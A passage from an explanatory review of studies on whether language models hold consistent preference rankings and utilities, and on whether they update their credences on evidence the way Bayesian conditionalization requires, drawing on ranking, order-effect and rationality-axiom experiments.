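In most cases, several rankings predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, and the improvement was largest for half-lives and sacrifices. But several rankings don't always mean several goals. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which shows conflicting beliefs, or at least conflicting guesses, about a fact.

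Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for this account. They gave five models short descriptions of wrongdoing that violated seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing, and asked which of two violations was worse. The principles form 21 pairs, and testing these at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation produced 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in total. With reasoning turned off, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

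In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the model's more likely choices followed a single ranking. That is far more than chance would produce, since only about 0.24% of possible patterns of choice among seven options follow a single ranking. But in just 8 sets (13%), the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair. Only 13 sets (22%) fitted any mixture of rankings.

Reversing the order of the two descriptions in each pair also changed the rankings in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and the second least serious in the other. Even a consistent ranking may not reflect a model's values. If the descriptions always appeared in the same sequence, a model that picked the first of each pair would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the order would reverse that ranking.

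When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. For three of those models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set, so averaging had created a consistency that the separate answers lacked.

The two studies may differ partly because Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings to answers pooled over different wordings and orders, and pooled answers are more likely to fit a mixture of rankings. The tests also differ in strictness. Several rankings can predict answers better than one without fitting them exactly, but Wasson's test requires an exact fit. A model that picks A over B and B over C 95% of the time each must pick A over C at least 90% of the time to fit any mixture, so 89% would fail Wasson's test. The studies also used different models.

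The 94% accuracy of Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities is compatible with both results. A single ranking can predict most choices because most pairs are far apart, even if the remaining errors follow a pattern. In DeepSeek-R1's answers about cities, for example, only 5.7% of triples broke the condition that Chawla and colleagues tested.

A further study suggests that a model's apparent goals depend partly on what the prompt asks it to be. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found that they complied more often when they could reason before answering. With reasoning on, a small model called Qwen3-4B accepted or refused gambles almost exactly according to their expected value, so it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. Telling it to feel mild fear or anger changed its choices but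 made them only slightly less consistent. With mild fear it never gambled, and with anger it accepted some gambles with a lower expected value than the safe option.

A model that reacts like this may still have a stable goal. If its goal is to do what the user asks, and the user asks it to act frightened, refusing gambles serves that goal. Its attitude to risk is then part of the role it is playing, and a utility function fitted to its choices in one role won't predict its choices in another. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the gamble had the higher expected value but that the user wanted it to show fear.

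Reversing the order of two options is different from assigning a role, because the user hasn't asked for anything new. No plausible goal explains why loyalty should matter more when it comes second. The evidence fits neither a single fixed utility function nor a fixed set of several. In these studies, models usually had a fairly stable ranking when the options differed greatly, roles in the prompt could replace that ranking, and position often decided the close cases. It is still unclear how much of the instability remains when models can reason before answering, because Wasson's and Buchanan's studies both required immediate answers.

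### Whether models update on evidence

Hofweber and colleagues argue that conditionalization doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is a rule for responding to evidence and models don't perceive anything. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or by editing the network directly, but the model doesn't reason its way to the change. Norms of coherence still apply afterwards. If an edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also stop saying that the tower is in France. The researchers' experiments with artificial text found that current methods of updating a model fall far short of ideal Bayesian updating.

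That result concerns changes to the network, but most of what a model learns while working comes through its prompt. A model that runs a program and reads the output has something very like evidence, and so does a model that reads a news report about events it can't observe.

In one sense, every language model conditionalizes perfectly. Its probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so adding a sentence to the prompt changes the probabilities of all later text exactly as conditionalization requires. But the evidence is only that the text contains this sentence, which the model may treat as fact, fiction or a mistake.

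We could test whether a model conditionalizes on facts by using Hofweber's definition of credence and the eclipse of 1919. Suppose that, in separate conversations, a model has credence 0.3 that starlight bends near the Sun, and 0.2 that starlight bends there and general relativity is true. If we then tell the model that astronomers have observed the bending, and its credence in the bending rises to 1, its credence in general relativity should be 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. The way a model calculates token probabilities doesn't guarantee this, because the three credences come from its answers to three different questions. If its credence in the bending stays below 1 after the report, a smaller change could be rational.

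We could also test whether a model's credences depend on the order in which it reads two independent reports. An agent that conditionalizes on both ends up with the same credences in either order. Position strongly affects models' choices, which is a reason to doubt that their credences would always pass this test.

When a conversation ends, a model without a separate memory loses what it learned and starts the next one with its original credences. If the agent exists only within a single conversation, this breaks no rule, because the agent no longer exists when the credences reset. If the agent is the underlying model, it discards its evidence after every conversation, although conditionalization would require it to keep its updated credences.
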